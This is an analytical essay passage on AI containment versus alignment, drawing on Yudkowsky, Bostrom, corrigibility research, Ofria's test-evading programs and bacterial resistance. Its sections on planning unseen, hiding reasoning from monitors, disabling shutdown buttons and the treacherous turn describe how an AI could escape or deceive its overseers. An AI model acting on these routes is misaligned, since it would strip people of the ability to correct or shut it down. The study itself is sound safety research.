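2. The set of actions is open-ended, so defenders cannot find and remove every harmful action of this kind.
3. The system is so much more capable than the defenders that it can find one they have missed.
4. It has time to do this without the defenders noticing.
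5. The defence stays the same until the system acts.

If all five are true, the system will take a harmful action, even if nobody can say which one. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the argument for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare humanity to a person playing against a very strong chess program, who can predict that they will lose but not how the game will go.

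### Looking for an open route

A made-up example shows how much difference planning can make. Suppose that 1 percent of the possible routes past a defence are open, and that an attacker cannot tell which ones without examining them. An attacker who tries one route at random succeeds 1 percent of the time. A planner that can examine routes in its head, and attempts one only after finding an opening, does much better. If it examines *n* routes, its chance of finding at least one opening is

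1 − 0.99ⁿ.

That is 63 percent for 100 routes and 99 percent for 500.

A blind attacker who made 100 attempts would also have a 63 percent chance of success. But the guards can see the first attempt fail, close similar routes and start looking for the attacker. The planner's 99 failures may leave no trace, so the first attempt the guards see could be the one that works.

Large numbers can partly make up for a lack of planning. A million bacteria that differ slightly from one another try many different ways to get past a defence at once, whereas a million identical machine replicators may all try the same one.

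The result also depends heavily on what fraction of routes are open. If one in a million is open instead of one in a hundred, the planner has only a 0.05 percent chance of finding an open route by examining 500, and would have to examine about 700,000 to have an even chance. If no route is open, it gains nothing however long it searches.

### Bridge cables

The suspension bridge that Drexler used as his example of reliability needs five cables. Each breaks at random about once a year, and a repair takes a day. With one spare, the bridge falls only if two cables break on the same day. With *n* cables, *k* = *n* − 4 must break together, and the chance of this on any one day is approximately

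C(*n*, *k*) ÷ 365ᵏ,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cables out of *n*. The web edition of the book carries a note that a reader found a problem with Drexler's mathematics, and the formula does give different figures from his. The last column of the table adds a saboteur who needs five minutes to cut each cable.

| Cables | Number that must fail | Drexler's estimate of lifetime | Recalculated lifetime | Time for the saboteur |
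|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | About 10 years | About 24 years | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 6 | Over 10 million years | About 31 billion years | 30 minutes |
| 15 | 11 | Over 10,000 times the age of the Earth | About 3 × 10²² years | 55 minutes |

Drexler's conclusion is therefore stronger than he realised. Going from six cables to fifteen makes the bridge last about 10²¹ times as long against accidents, but only five and a half times as long against the saboteur. Accidents destroy the bridge only if they coincide, and each additional accident required makes that hundreds of times less likely, whereas a saboteur can move on to the next cable.

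Spare cables are much more useful when somebody is watching the bridge. If guards have a 20 percent chance of catching the saboteur at each cut, the saboteur has a 64 percent chance of bringing down the six-cable bridge, but only a 9 percent chance with fifteen cables. Each extra cable reduces the saboteur's chance of success by a fifth, so the protection compounds, as it does against accidents.

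This works only if the saboteur has to cut the cables one by one. They may all run to the same anchorage, and blowing that up would take one attempt. For reliable transport between two islands, Drexler suggests two well-separated bridges of different designs, plus a tunnel, a ferry and a pair of airports. A saboteur would then need several plans and sets of tools, unless all the crossings depended on one thing, such as the electricity supply.

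### If escape is not the best option

The premise that harmful actions score highest is easy to overlook in these examples, because a saboteur has already decided to do damage. A machine might expect a higher score from staying within the rules. Suppose that staying within the rules scores 50 points, a successful escape scores 100, and a failed one scores nothing. Trying to escape is then better only if the chance of success is above 50 percent. A fixed defence that failed three times in ten would be enough to keep the machine inside.

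A goal without an upper limit changes this. If a paperclip maximizer could make a million paperclips by staying inside and 10³⁰ by escaping, it should try to escape whenever its chance of success is better than one in 10²⁴. People are unlikely to be able to build a wall that reliable. How reliable a defence must be therefore depends on how much the system's goal rewards getting past it. If designers can limit that reward, or give the system a goal that harmful actions do not serve, the argument no longer shows that the defence will fail.

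### How large the capability gap must be

Suppose the defenders have already examined 450 of the planner's 500 routes and closed every opening they found. Only 50 routes remain untested, so the planner's chance of finding an opening falls from 99 percent to about 40 percent. If the defenders have examined 495, it falls to about 5 percent. Examining routes the planner isn't considering would hardly help, so the defenders need to think of the same ones. A large capability gap makes this difficult, since the planner may consider routes that would never occur to them.

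In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog, mainly about whether any AI would get so far ahead. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself extremely quickly. Hanson begins with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help its engineers build better tools. The company keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

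The nearest real case Hanson knows is Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would rapidly improve one another. By 1968 his team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Yet the team did not pull ahead of others. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson concludes that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

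Hanson also says the winner's lead tends to be larger when success depends on a few crucial design choices and when past victories help a competitor win again. It tends to be smaller when competitors can copy one another, use the same standards or need one another's products. He thinks information leaked more easily in farming and industry, and that this is the main reason they spread more evenly than the earliest form of life, which left no trace of any rival. He expects leaks to help keep leads small in future too.

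Yudkowsky accepts the listed factors but adds others. The most important is how quickly a competitor can use what it produces to make its next improvement. He thinks this explains why human brains gave our species a much greater advantage than Engelbart's tools gave his team. He also doubts that AI projects with different values would share information as scientists do. Hanson replies that he does not see why AI systems would build on their own successes any more than human teams with tools do.

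Engelbart's case is weaker evidence about an AI that can do research itself. His computers helped people think, but people still had to come up with the ideas, so improvement could go no faster than they did. An AI that produced its own ideas would remove that limit, but it would still have to wait for experiments and for factories to make better computers. It might also need the thousands of small insights that Hanson describes.

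Hanson's argument is also about one project getting ahead of the others. If he is right, defenders will have access to AI systems nearly as capable as the one they are defending against. But all of these systems could still be far more capable than unaided people. In that case, people could not rely on fixed defences they designed alone. The optimizer argument would not rule out a good defence that other AI systems helped to design, provided those systems were trustworthy.

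The speed at which AI improves also matters. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* separates how much more capable than people AI can become from how quickly and cheaply it could get there. If a very large gap took decades to open, defenders would have many chances to test and replace their defences while the systems were still only slightly more capable than people.

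A capable system can also start with a handicap. In reply to *Optimization*, one reader wrote that with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet he might be able to build a motor vehicle, but that on a desert island he could build at most a litter or perhaps a wooden bicycle. Even Kasparov would probably lose to a grandmaster if he had to play without his queen. Containment may therefore be useful even when it has gaps, because it takes away tools, money and information the system could use to exploit them. No one knows how large a handicap would cancel a given advantage in intelligence. Chess may be a poor guide, because both players can use only the pieces on the board.

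### Actions that defenders can list

Some fixed defences do hold against every possible opponent. Yudkowsky mentions a program that plays provably correct checkers from the normal starting position. No opponent, however intelligent, can beat it within the rules of checkers. The program does not adapt or learn, and does not need to, because its authors have dealt with every position its opponent could reach.

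Engineers can do something similar for some software by proving that a program always meets its specification. The proof holds against a superintelligence as well as a careless user, but it covers only what the specification describes and assumes that the computer behaves as expected. The opponent of a perfect checkers program could still win by bribing the referee, and a verified lock wouldn't keep an intruder out if the person with the key opened the door.

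A secret key can withstand an optimizer's guesses and still be bypassed. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tested 10¹⁸ of them every second would need more than five trillion years, on average, to find the key, and a machine a million times faster would still need more than five million years. If guessing were the only way in, intelligence would make little difference. But an optimizer could instead look for a mistake in how people had made or stored the key, or for somebody who could be persuaded to use it.

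Defenders can reduce the number of possible actions by permitting only those they have checked, instead of forbidding those they know to be bad. Arbital recommends this for AI. A system limited to ten well-understood actions is closer to noughts and crosses than to the real world. It is also less useful than one free to invent its own methods, so Vinge's point about competition applies again. A permitted action may also have wide effects, as "give advice" does in Vinge's example. The argument fails entirely if the list is complete and every action on it is safe, but if the list is only partly complete, a capable system is likely to look next at whatever it leaves out.

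### Defences that change

The programmers in Arbital's happiness example revise the penalties every time they find a problem, so their defence is not fixed. Their method works until the AI can prevent further revisions. The example therefore illustrates how patching can fail as well as fixed rules, and the outcome depends on whether the programmers can keep making corrections for as long as they need to.

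Changing a defence can also spoil an attacker's plans. Suppose that defenders rearrange a random tenth of their system every day. A route that is open today has a 48 percent chance of remaining untouched after a week, so a human burglar who needed a week to prepare would find about half of all plans out of date.

The same defence would seem almost fixed to Vinge's prisoner, who at a million times human speed would have about 2,700 years of thinking time in a single day. Whether a defence is fixed therefore depends on how quickly the attacker can plan and act. Monthly security reviews may be enough to adapt to human attackers but too slow to adapt to a fast machine. Automated defenders could react much faster, but people would have to trust them to act alone, as they would have had to trust Drexler's shields.

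An adaptive defence also has to survive the attacks it learns from. This is easier if attackers start with small attempts that reveal them. A planner that can avoid unsuccessful attempts gives defenders fewer chances to learn, and a sufficiently harmful success could leave no one able to apply what was learned from it. If defenders can adapt faster than the system plans, and can recover from its early successes, the argument proves only that they will suffer losses and must keep working.

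### Planning without being seen

The planner in the route example never makes a mistake about which routes are open, but a real one would have to rely on its model of the defence. If 1 percent of routes are open, and the planner recognises all of them but also judges 5 percent of the closed routes to be open, only about one in six of the routes it selects will work. Examining more routes will not improve this ratio, because the planner will find more false openings along with the real ones. Its first attempt will probably fail, and the guards will see it.

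Some events are hard to predict even for a very good planner. A tiny error in the measured position of a billiard ball grows with each collision. If each collision makes the error ten times larger, a planner with measurements a million times more accurate can predict only six more collisions. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* points out that intelligence gives no advantage at fair roulette, a slight one at blackjack and a large one at chess. How much it would help against a particular defence depends on which of these games the defence most resembles, and defenders can add randomness deliberately.

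Unpredictability protects the defenders only partly. The friend driving to the airport does not need to forecast every traffic light, and can respond to each one on reaching it. A planner could likewise correct its course as it went. But it would then be acting before it had a complete plan, and each step would give the guards a chance to notice it.

Guards may also be able to watch the planning itself. In Arbital's example, the programmers discover the heroin plan before the AI carries it out, either because they can inspect its reasoning or because it checks its plans with them. If guards have a 1 percent chance of noticing each harmful route the planner considers, a search of 500 routes gives the planner a 99 percent chance of finding an opening and the guards the same chance of noticing the search. If the guards stop the search as soon as they notice it, the planner has only about an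 even chance of finding an opening first.

A planner that knew about the monitoring might consider fewer routes or reason in a way the guards could not interpret. It would have to work out how to do that without revealing the attempt. If the guards can read its reasoning reliably from the beginning, they can find the gaps in their defence when the planner does and close them before it acts.

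## How alignment became the priority over containment and defence

In June 2001, five months after arguing online that AI should come before nanotechnology, Yudkowsky released version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI*. His employer, the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), published it. The work's opening pages include praise from Drexler, who said the institute had begun to fill "one of the greatest remaining blank spots" in the picture of humanity's future.

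### The adversarial attitude

Yudkowsky uses "adversarial attitude" to mean treating an AI like a person who might rebel. People with this attitude keep adding safeguards against things that could only happen long after the AI had started to go wrong. He thinks these safeguards are misplaced: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

He reasons that a goal-directed AI does whatever best serves its goals, so a rule against hurting people matters only if those goals give it a reason to hurt someone. By then, its makers have already built it wrongly.

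An AI that can rewrite its own program could remove a rule meant to restrict it. The programmers might add an inhibition to protect the rule, and another to protect that inhibition. Yudkowsky calls this the "Adversarial Swamp". Every new ability gives the AI another possible way round its restrictions, so the programmers start to prefer a stupider machine than the one they set out to build.

He adds that a self-modifying AI would not necessarily keep what its programmers wrote into its source code. If they wrote in a craving for ice cream, the AI would find the code and consider whether it had a good reason to want ice cream. It could learn from the code only that a programmer once thought the craving was a good idea.

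Yudkowsky designed for the worst case, assuming that nobody could restrain the AI by force and that it had advanced nanotechnology. Engineers similarly design a toll bridge for ten times the expected traffic, mostly heavy lorries, even though a cautious forecast of its revenue would assume few crossings. An AI that stayed friendly under those conditions could probably be trusted in less demanding roles, such as running traffic lights. So in 2001 he assumed that containment would fail partly as a safety margin, although he also thought a very rapid rise to superintelligence was the most likely outcome.

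Yudkowsky still wanted safeguards, provided that the AI agreed to them. He thought a young Friendly AI would recommend precautions for another new and untested AI, and should recommend the same for itself because it would have no vanity. One of his precautions was a "flight recorder", which would copy the AI's thoughts in readable form to storage that the AI could not alter. If a later version decided to hide something, the recorder would have saved that decision before the hiding began.

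Suppose the recorder reduces useful work by one unit if the AI stays friendly, and prevents 100 units of harm if the AI goes wrong. A Friendly AI should want the recorder whenever it thinks the chance of going wrong is above about 1 percent. But an AI whose goals are already wrong would count the prevented harm as a loss, and might agree to the recorder only to avoid suspicion. Consent therefore helps much more when a good AI might later go bad than when its makers got the goals wrong from the start.

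The argument against restraint doesn't account for goals that are slightly wrong, or wrong only in rare situations. In those cases, a restriction might prevent serious harm while the programmers found the mistake, as long as the AI could not remove the restriction. Yudkowsky expected that period to be very short, so he put little weight on restraint.

### Two chapters in one book

In 2008 Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection with separate chapters on AI and nanotechnology. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote the AI chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He sorts proposals for reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate. Some need everybody, some a majority, and some only a small group with enough talent and money. He thinks it is hard to raise a hundred million dollars but much harder to change the politics of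 the whole world.

A small group could, in principle, build the first superintelligent AI to be friendly. If that AI quickly became far more capable than everything else, the future would depend mainly on its goals, and other people's mistakes would matter less. Deliberately limited AIs would not help much, because somebody else could still build an unlimited one. Yudkowsky accepts that if no single AI could do catastrophic damage, it might be enough for most AIs to be friendly, and laws could help by requiring researchers to report their safety methods or by penalising those whose AIs did harm.

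Yudkowsky thinks the relevant knowledge is scattered across fields such as decision theory and evolutionary biology. Outstanding work in most fields takes at least ten years of practice, so people would have to start training long before anyone urgently needed them. He wants multi-year grants for young scientists who are already interested. He fears that a sudden hundred million dollars would lead a thousand scientists to relabel their existing work and would produce "a mess of false solutions".

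The nanotechnology chapter, *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, is by Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. It covers economic disruption, destructive global government, greatly enhanced intelligence and environmental damage before ecophagy, the last danger on its list. Treder and Phoenix also warn of a fast arms race that leads to global war in their conference abstract *Small Machines, Big Choices*, and they think some form of international regulation may be necessary. They favour developing the technology responsibly while studying its risks.

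The two chapters' recommendations differ largely because the harm they describe comes from different sources. A nanofactory makes whatever its owner orders, so even a perfectly reliable one would produce weapons on request, and somebody has to restrain the owner. In Yudkowsky's chapter, the machine chooses its own actions, and its designers can try to influence those choices directly.

Aligning a machine would not remove the danger of war if the machine simply served its owner. In 2001 Yudkowsky imagined a Friendly AI that would work on defences against nanotechnology but refuse to work on weapons. Alignment, as the term was usually used later, does not guarantee such a refusal, since the owner might want weapons. People who rely on alignment still need some of the regulation that Phoenix and Treder wanted.

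### Limiting abilities and shaping goals

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* framed the choice between containment and alignment for many later readers. It divides methods of controlling a superintelligence into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals.

| Method | What the makers do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability control** | | |
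| Boxing | Confine the system physically and restrict its communications | It has to communicate with someone to be useful |
| Incentives | Arrange rewards or penalties that make cooperation pay | It may become able to take the rewards itself |
| Stunting | Limit its computing power or information | Too little limits nothing, and too much makes it useless |
| Tripwires | Test for signs of danger and shut it down if they appear | It may learn to avoid the tests |
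| **Motivation selection** | | |
| Direct specification | Write down the goals or rules it should follow | Human values are very hard to state exactly |
| Domesticity | Give it modest goals that require little effect on the world | "Little effect" is hard to define |
| Indirect normativity | Give it a procedure for working out what people would value | The procedure itself must be right |
| Augmentation | Start from a mind with good motives and enhance it | The motives may change along the way |

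He puts incentives on the capability side of his division, even though they work through what the system wants. A reward changes the system's circumstances but not its underlying goals. A machine that cooperates only for the reward has a reason to stop when it can get more without cooperating.

Bostrom calls capability control "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure", because a system's makers will eventually want to use it, which means letting it affect the world. Unless they planned to keep it confined forever, they would need to have its goals right by then.

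Containment that is good enough for ten years may be poor over fifty, because the risk of failure accumulates. Suppose containment at one laboratory has a 2 percent chance of failing each year. The chance of at least one failure is about 18 percent over ten years and 64 percent over fifty. Five laboratories with equally good containment would reach 64 percent in ten years. If the systems also become more capable every year, the risk rises faster.

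Bostrom thinks that studying a confined system to learn its goals could mislead its makers. A weak system with harmful goals may do better by behaving well until it is strong enough to achieve them, so good behaviour in confinement would be poor evidence of good behaviour after release. He calls the switch to harmful behaviour the "treacherous turn".

But containment can still be very valuable as a temporary measure, because it gives people time to work on a system's goals and may limit the damage from early mistakes. If confined systems could help researchers solve the problem of motivation, containment would not need to be permanent. Researchers have kept working on it throughout this period, and Bostrom himself recommends combining methods. His division puts alignment at the centre because he thinks safety eventually has to come from it.

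### A machine that accepts correction

Motivation selection still leaves the makers with only one chance if the finished machine will not let them correct its goals. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong addressed this problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. Omohundro had argued that a chess robot would resist being turned off. Soares and his colleagues look for a design that gives the machine no reason to resist, rather than accepting its resistance and trying to overpower it through containment.

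*Corrigibility* asks for more than a machine that lets people press its off switch. The machine should not deceive or manipulate its programmers, it should repair broken safety measures or at least tell someone about them, and any new machines it builds should be corrigible too. In 2001, Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI to welcome correction because it shared its programmers' aims. *Corrigibility* asks the machine to cooperate even when the programmers have got the aims wrong, which is when they most need its cooperation.

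An invented example shows why this is difficult. A machine's expected output is 100 paperclips if it keeps running and zero if it is off. There is a 50 percent chance that its operators will press a shutdown button. The machine can disable the button or frighten the operators into pressing it, and either action lowers its score by the equivalent of five paperclips. The table gives its expected score under three scoring rules.

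| Score if the button is pressed | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Frighten the operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | **95** | −5 |
| 200 | 150 | 95 | **195** |
| 100 | **100** | 95 | 95 |

With no reward for shutting down, the machine disables the button. With a large reward, it tries to get itself shut down. It leaves the button alone only when both outcomes are worth the same. Armstrong had proposed a general way to arrange this, called utility indifference. When somebody presses the button, the machine gets a compensation equal to

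expected score if nobody presses − expected shutdown score if somebody does.

The designers still have to make sure that the system shuts down once the button is pressed. In the model, they do this by having it pursue a separate shutdown goal from that moment.

A machine that is indifferent to being shut down has no reason to protect its shutdown button. If it were scored on the number of paperclips it made, and could turn the button's wiring into one more paperclip without losing any others, disabling the button would raise its score from 100 to 101. It would also have no reason to give its helper machines an off switch. Soares and his colleagues found that no method they examined met all their requirements, and they left the problem open.

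This work makes it harder to separate alignment from containment. The button is an outside control of the kind Yudkowsky doubted in 2001, but it works only if the machine's goals allow it to. The goals of a corrigible machine could also be less perfect, because people could fix mistakes after switching it on.

### Why the priorities changed

Some people who had feared both nanotechnology and AI chose to work on AI, and most of those who worked on AI safety chose to concentrate on the machine's goals instead of its confinement. The argument that an optimizer gets round any fixed defence helps explain mainly the second choice.

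The best-documented cause of the choice of AI is the argument about which technology should arrive first. Yudkowsky made it repeatedly at the time. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?* quotes him as writing that without some kind of transhuman intelligence "*real soon*, we're dead meat". He repeated the argument in *Creating Friendly AI* and again in 2008. In 2001 he still thought AI was the safer technology, so fear of AI cannot have first drawn him to it.

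*Creating Friendly AI* explains why Yudkowsky focused on an AI's goals rather than on confining it. He rules out any solution that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or believing false information, because such solutions "will fail utterly in the long term". Bostrom gave similar reasons in 2014. Both men may have had other motives too, but they stated these reasons clearly and drew the conclusion you would expect from them.

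Yudkowsky's later account complicates the timing. In his 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he credits an "insight into optimization" with showing him that he could fail. Yet he had already rejected restraint in 2001, when he hoped to win "cleanly, safely". The idea of optimization therefore seems to have done more to make him afraid of getting the goals wrong than to make him focus on goals in the first place. This is an inference from two documents written seven years apart, and the later one relies on his memory.

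The founders' skills may have mattered too. A programmer could start designing a goal system immediately, but nobody could build an active shield without assemblers. Yudkowsky, however, wrote in 2001 that he chose AI as "the one thing in the entire world that most needed doing", and that if he had just stumbled into a career, he would have become a physicist like his father, or perhaps an ordinary programmer. He says he also considered working on human intelligence enhancement, but decided against it mainly because he expected it to come too late.

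But *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* also partly supports the explanation from skills. Yudkowsky thinks he failed to stop and reconsider in 2001 mostly because he could not bear to give up saying "I'm ready to start coding". This shows that a programmer's habits affected how fast he wanted to go, but not that they determined his choice of subject.

Worry about near-term nanotechnology declined too late to explain that choice, since in 2001 Yudkowsky still expected a nanotechnological war. The decline better explains what newcomers and donors did later. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a June 2015 overview for donors, found no scientific consensus on whether Drexler's kind of manufacturing was possible. Drexler and Phoenix thought it might arrive within a decade with heavy investment and agreement on how to proceed. The three other specialists GiveWell interviewed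 expected it later. They all thought that, unless there was a secret project, a sudden dangerous advance was very unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely.

Donors could therefore wait, and there was also little for them to fund. Drexler told GiveWell that he knew of no technical research agenda for reducing the risks of nanotechnology like those that MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, another group concerned with AI risk, had proposed for AI. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, roughly twelve times the Foresight Institute's 2013 revenue of about $814,000. These figures show where money was going, but not how far the optimizer argument persuaded donors.

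By then machine learning, in which programs learn from examples or rewards, was advancing quickly. A neural network had won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, and in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. This progress made Yudkowsky's old worry that careless people might build AI seem less remote, and gave researchers real systems whose goals they could study.

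In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues consider a cleaning robot that loses points whenever it sees a mess. The robot might score well by switching off its camera. It could do this without being more intelligent than its designers or getting past any defences. Amodei and colleagues say that researchers can study such accidents without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligence.

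The robot is still a small-scale example of what the optimizer argument describes, since it finds a high-scoring action that its designers forgot to rule out. But a machine-learning researcher could want to fix the camera problem without having any opinion about whether a superintelligence could escape from a box. The growth of machine learning probably brought many people into alignment research for this more ordinary reason. It is impossible to tell how many from the founders' writings, which cover only the founders' own reasons for starting.

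## What bacteria, digital organisms and AI agents have done when blocked

If the argument about optimizers is right, an attacker that can plan should do much better against a fixed defence than one that cannot. Researchers cannot test this on a superintelligence, but they have watched several less capable attackers face barriers. These attackers range from bacteria, which cannot plan, to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps and can write and run software.

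### Bacteria on a giant plate

*Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes* (Baym, Lieberman and colleagues, 2016) describes a dish 120 centimetres long and 60 wide, built to watch bacteria evolve resistance to an antibiotic. The researchers filled it with bands of jelly, with no drug in the bands at the two ends. The next bands in contained three times the dose of trimethoprim that stops ordinary *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Each band after that contained ten times as much as the one before, up to 3,000 times that dose in the middle. The researchers put *E. coli* at the ends and photographed the dish at intervals.

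The bacteria spread until the dose stopped them. Eventually a mutant that could survive the next dose appeared near the edge, and its descendants spread into the new band. After ten days they had covered the middle, and samples from there withstood 10,000 times as much trimethoprim as their ancestors. In a similar dish with ciprofloxacin, where the central dose was 20,000 times the usual limit, they took 12 days and became 100,000 times as resistant. *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance* reports a similar result for ampicillin, with bacteria reaching the highest dose within nine days.

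The defence was fixed, because the experimenters never changed the doses during a run. Bacteria overcame it in less than two weeks, though they cannot represent an antibiotic or the person who put it there.

But a large enough increase in dose did stop the bacteria. When Baym and colleagues put a drug-free band right next to the band with the highest dose, no lineage got across. When they put one band with a moderate dose in between, the bacteria crossed, though they had more trouble if that dose was too high.

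To see why the middle band matters, suppose one bacterium in a hundred million has a mutation that lets it survive the moderate dose, and surviving the highest dose also requires a second, equally rare mutation. Among ten billion bacteria, about a hundred will have the first mutation, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that any has both. If there is a middle band, the hundred can move into it and multiply to ten billion, and about a hundred of those will also have the second mutation.

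A planner would not need the middle band. Someone who knows a door has two locks can bring both keys, even though neither key opens the door alone. Selection can only build on changes that already help, so defenders can often stop it by making sure no single change helps much. They cannot rely on this defence against an attacker who can plan two steps ahead.

Some of the most resistant mutants also failed to spread because they appeared behind the advancing edge, where less resistant relatives blocked their way. When Baym and colleagues moved three of these mutants ahead of the edge, the mutants grew where the bacteria leading the advance could not. Unlike the researchers, natural selection could not pick out mutants that would do well further on or move them there.

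In the trimethoprim experiments, some lineages lost part of their error correction and mutated faster because of a mutation in a gene that helps to proofread copied DNA. The mutation arose independently at least six times. These lineages did not reach the highest resistance any sooner than the others. But they show that a copying error can damage the machinery that catches copying errors, which is a problem for anyone who, like Drexler, wants replicators that cannot evolve.

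Bacteria outside the laboratory can also pass genes to one another, which does much to spread resistance in hospitals. *Deciphering Common Genetic Pathways to Antibiotic Resistance in Escherichia coli*, a later study on a smaller plate, points out that its design did not capture this. On the other hand, the plate had no immune system, and nobody switched to a different drug when the first one began to fail. The experiment therefore shows how a fixed series of small barriers can fail, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when a doctor keeps changing the treatment.

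### Self-copying programs that slowed down when tested

Selection can also produce behaviour that looks like deception. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve computer programs. The programs copy themselves with occasional random changes, and some versions leave more copies than others.

One story comes from Charles Ofria of Michigan State University. Programs in his system ran faster if they performed certain tasks, and so copied themselves faster. He wanted to prevent that kind of improvement so he could study how well the programs withstood harmful mutations. Each time a program mutated, his system paused, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

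Copying speeds stayed level at first and then started to rise. Ofria discovered that his test always used the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. The system had deleted mutants that copied themselves quickly in the test, so the fast mutants that survived were those that happened to stop, with no awareness that they were being tested.

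Ofria then changed the test to use the same random mixture of inputs as the programs' normal environment. This helped, but speeds kept rising because programs had evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. A program that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing, and if it passed, its exact copies were not tested.

A program with a 50% chance of passing one test has less than one chance in a thousand of passing ten in a row. Instead of running separate tests, Ofria's third version tracked how fast each family line copied itself and deleted any program that would have reproduced faster than its ancestors. This worked because programs no longer had a test during which they could behave differently.

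Bostrom's "treacherous turn" requires a system that understands its situation and waits, but Ofria's programs produced a simple version of the same problem without understanding anything. Good behaviour in a test can therefore mislead people even when the tested system cannot plan to mislead them.

Patching loopholes one at a time also went much as Arbital describes in an experiment that, again, involved no planner. Peter Krcah wanted simulated creatures to evolve jumping, so he scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some became tall towers that never moved. He changed the score to the height gained by the block that started nearest the ground. Selection then produced creatures with long poles for bodies, which toppled over and swung their feet into the air. Some scored nearly ten times as well as before without jumping.

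William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms in the same place. The physicists corrected their model, but the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

In many of the other stories, the researchers succeeded after a patch or two. They could stop the program whenever they liked, inspect everything and change the rules, and nothing that evolved could prevent the next correction. As long as defenders have that control, an adaptive defence has a big advantage over blind trial and error. Lehman and colleagues selected their anecdotes from 90 submissions as a kind of "greatest hits", so the collection shows that such surprises happen but not how often.

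### Mirror bacteria

Bacteria on the plate and programs in Ofria's system had to change before they could get past a defence, but a replicator that the defence cannot recognise might not have to change.

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two forms, which are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses right-handed DNA and builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium, which does not exist, would use the opposite form of all these molecules. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) thought the ability to make one was at least a decade away. Two of them, writing in Think Global Health, gave a range of 10 to 30 years.

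They nevertheless concluded that nobody should make mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, and may fail to recognise reversed ones. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the organisms that eat bacteria might be unable to eat them. Adamala and colleagues compare mirror bacteria to an invasive species with few natural predators. In their worst case, the bacteria would cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including people.

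The human immune system is an adaptive defence because it can make antibodies against germs it has never encountered. To do this, it first has to cut up the germ's proteins. In experiments, mirror proteins have resisted this cutting and have not reliably triggered antibodies. An adaptive defence can therefore fail against an attacker that does not change, if it cannot complete the first step in adapting to it.

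These experiments used separate proteins rather than whole organisms, so the danger to ecosystems is inferred from biology and no one has observed it. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports that David Perrin, a synthetic chemist at the University of British Columbia, thought the article in *Science* exaggerated the danger and did not sufficiently cover how the immune system might respond, how complicated it is for a germ to cause disease, and how many drugs doctors have. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy research institute, notes that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently examined the 2024 analysis and supported its key findings. Most of the original group had begun as sceptics, and some had hoped to build mirror bacteria themselves.

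Scientists could make mirror bacteria depend on a nutrient that does not occur in nature, as with Drexler's synthetic vitamin. Adamala and colleagues do not think this would be enough, because the bacteria might evolve to survive without the nutrient or somebody might make a mistake. Several such dependencies would lower the risk without removing it. Someone could also remove the safeguard deliberately, which is why Drexler had worried about thieves, and doing so would be much easier than making the first mirror bacterium.

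Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but Adamala and colleagues doubt that anyone could deploy such countermeasures across whole ecosystems fast enough to stop the bacteria from spreading and evolving. Biologists have nothing like the monitoring machines that Freitas imagined.

Policy on mirror life has moved quickly, although no mirror organism exists. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* describes a statement from a 2025 biotechnology conference at Asilomar, California, which opposed creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risk. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. A US government policy of 28 July 2026 prohibits several kinds of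 dangerous research. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, a newsletter article for the campaign group Biosafety Now, quotes a footnote that includes the creation of mirror organisms.

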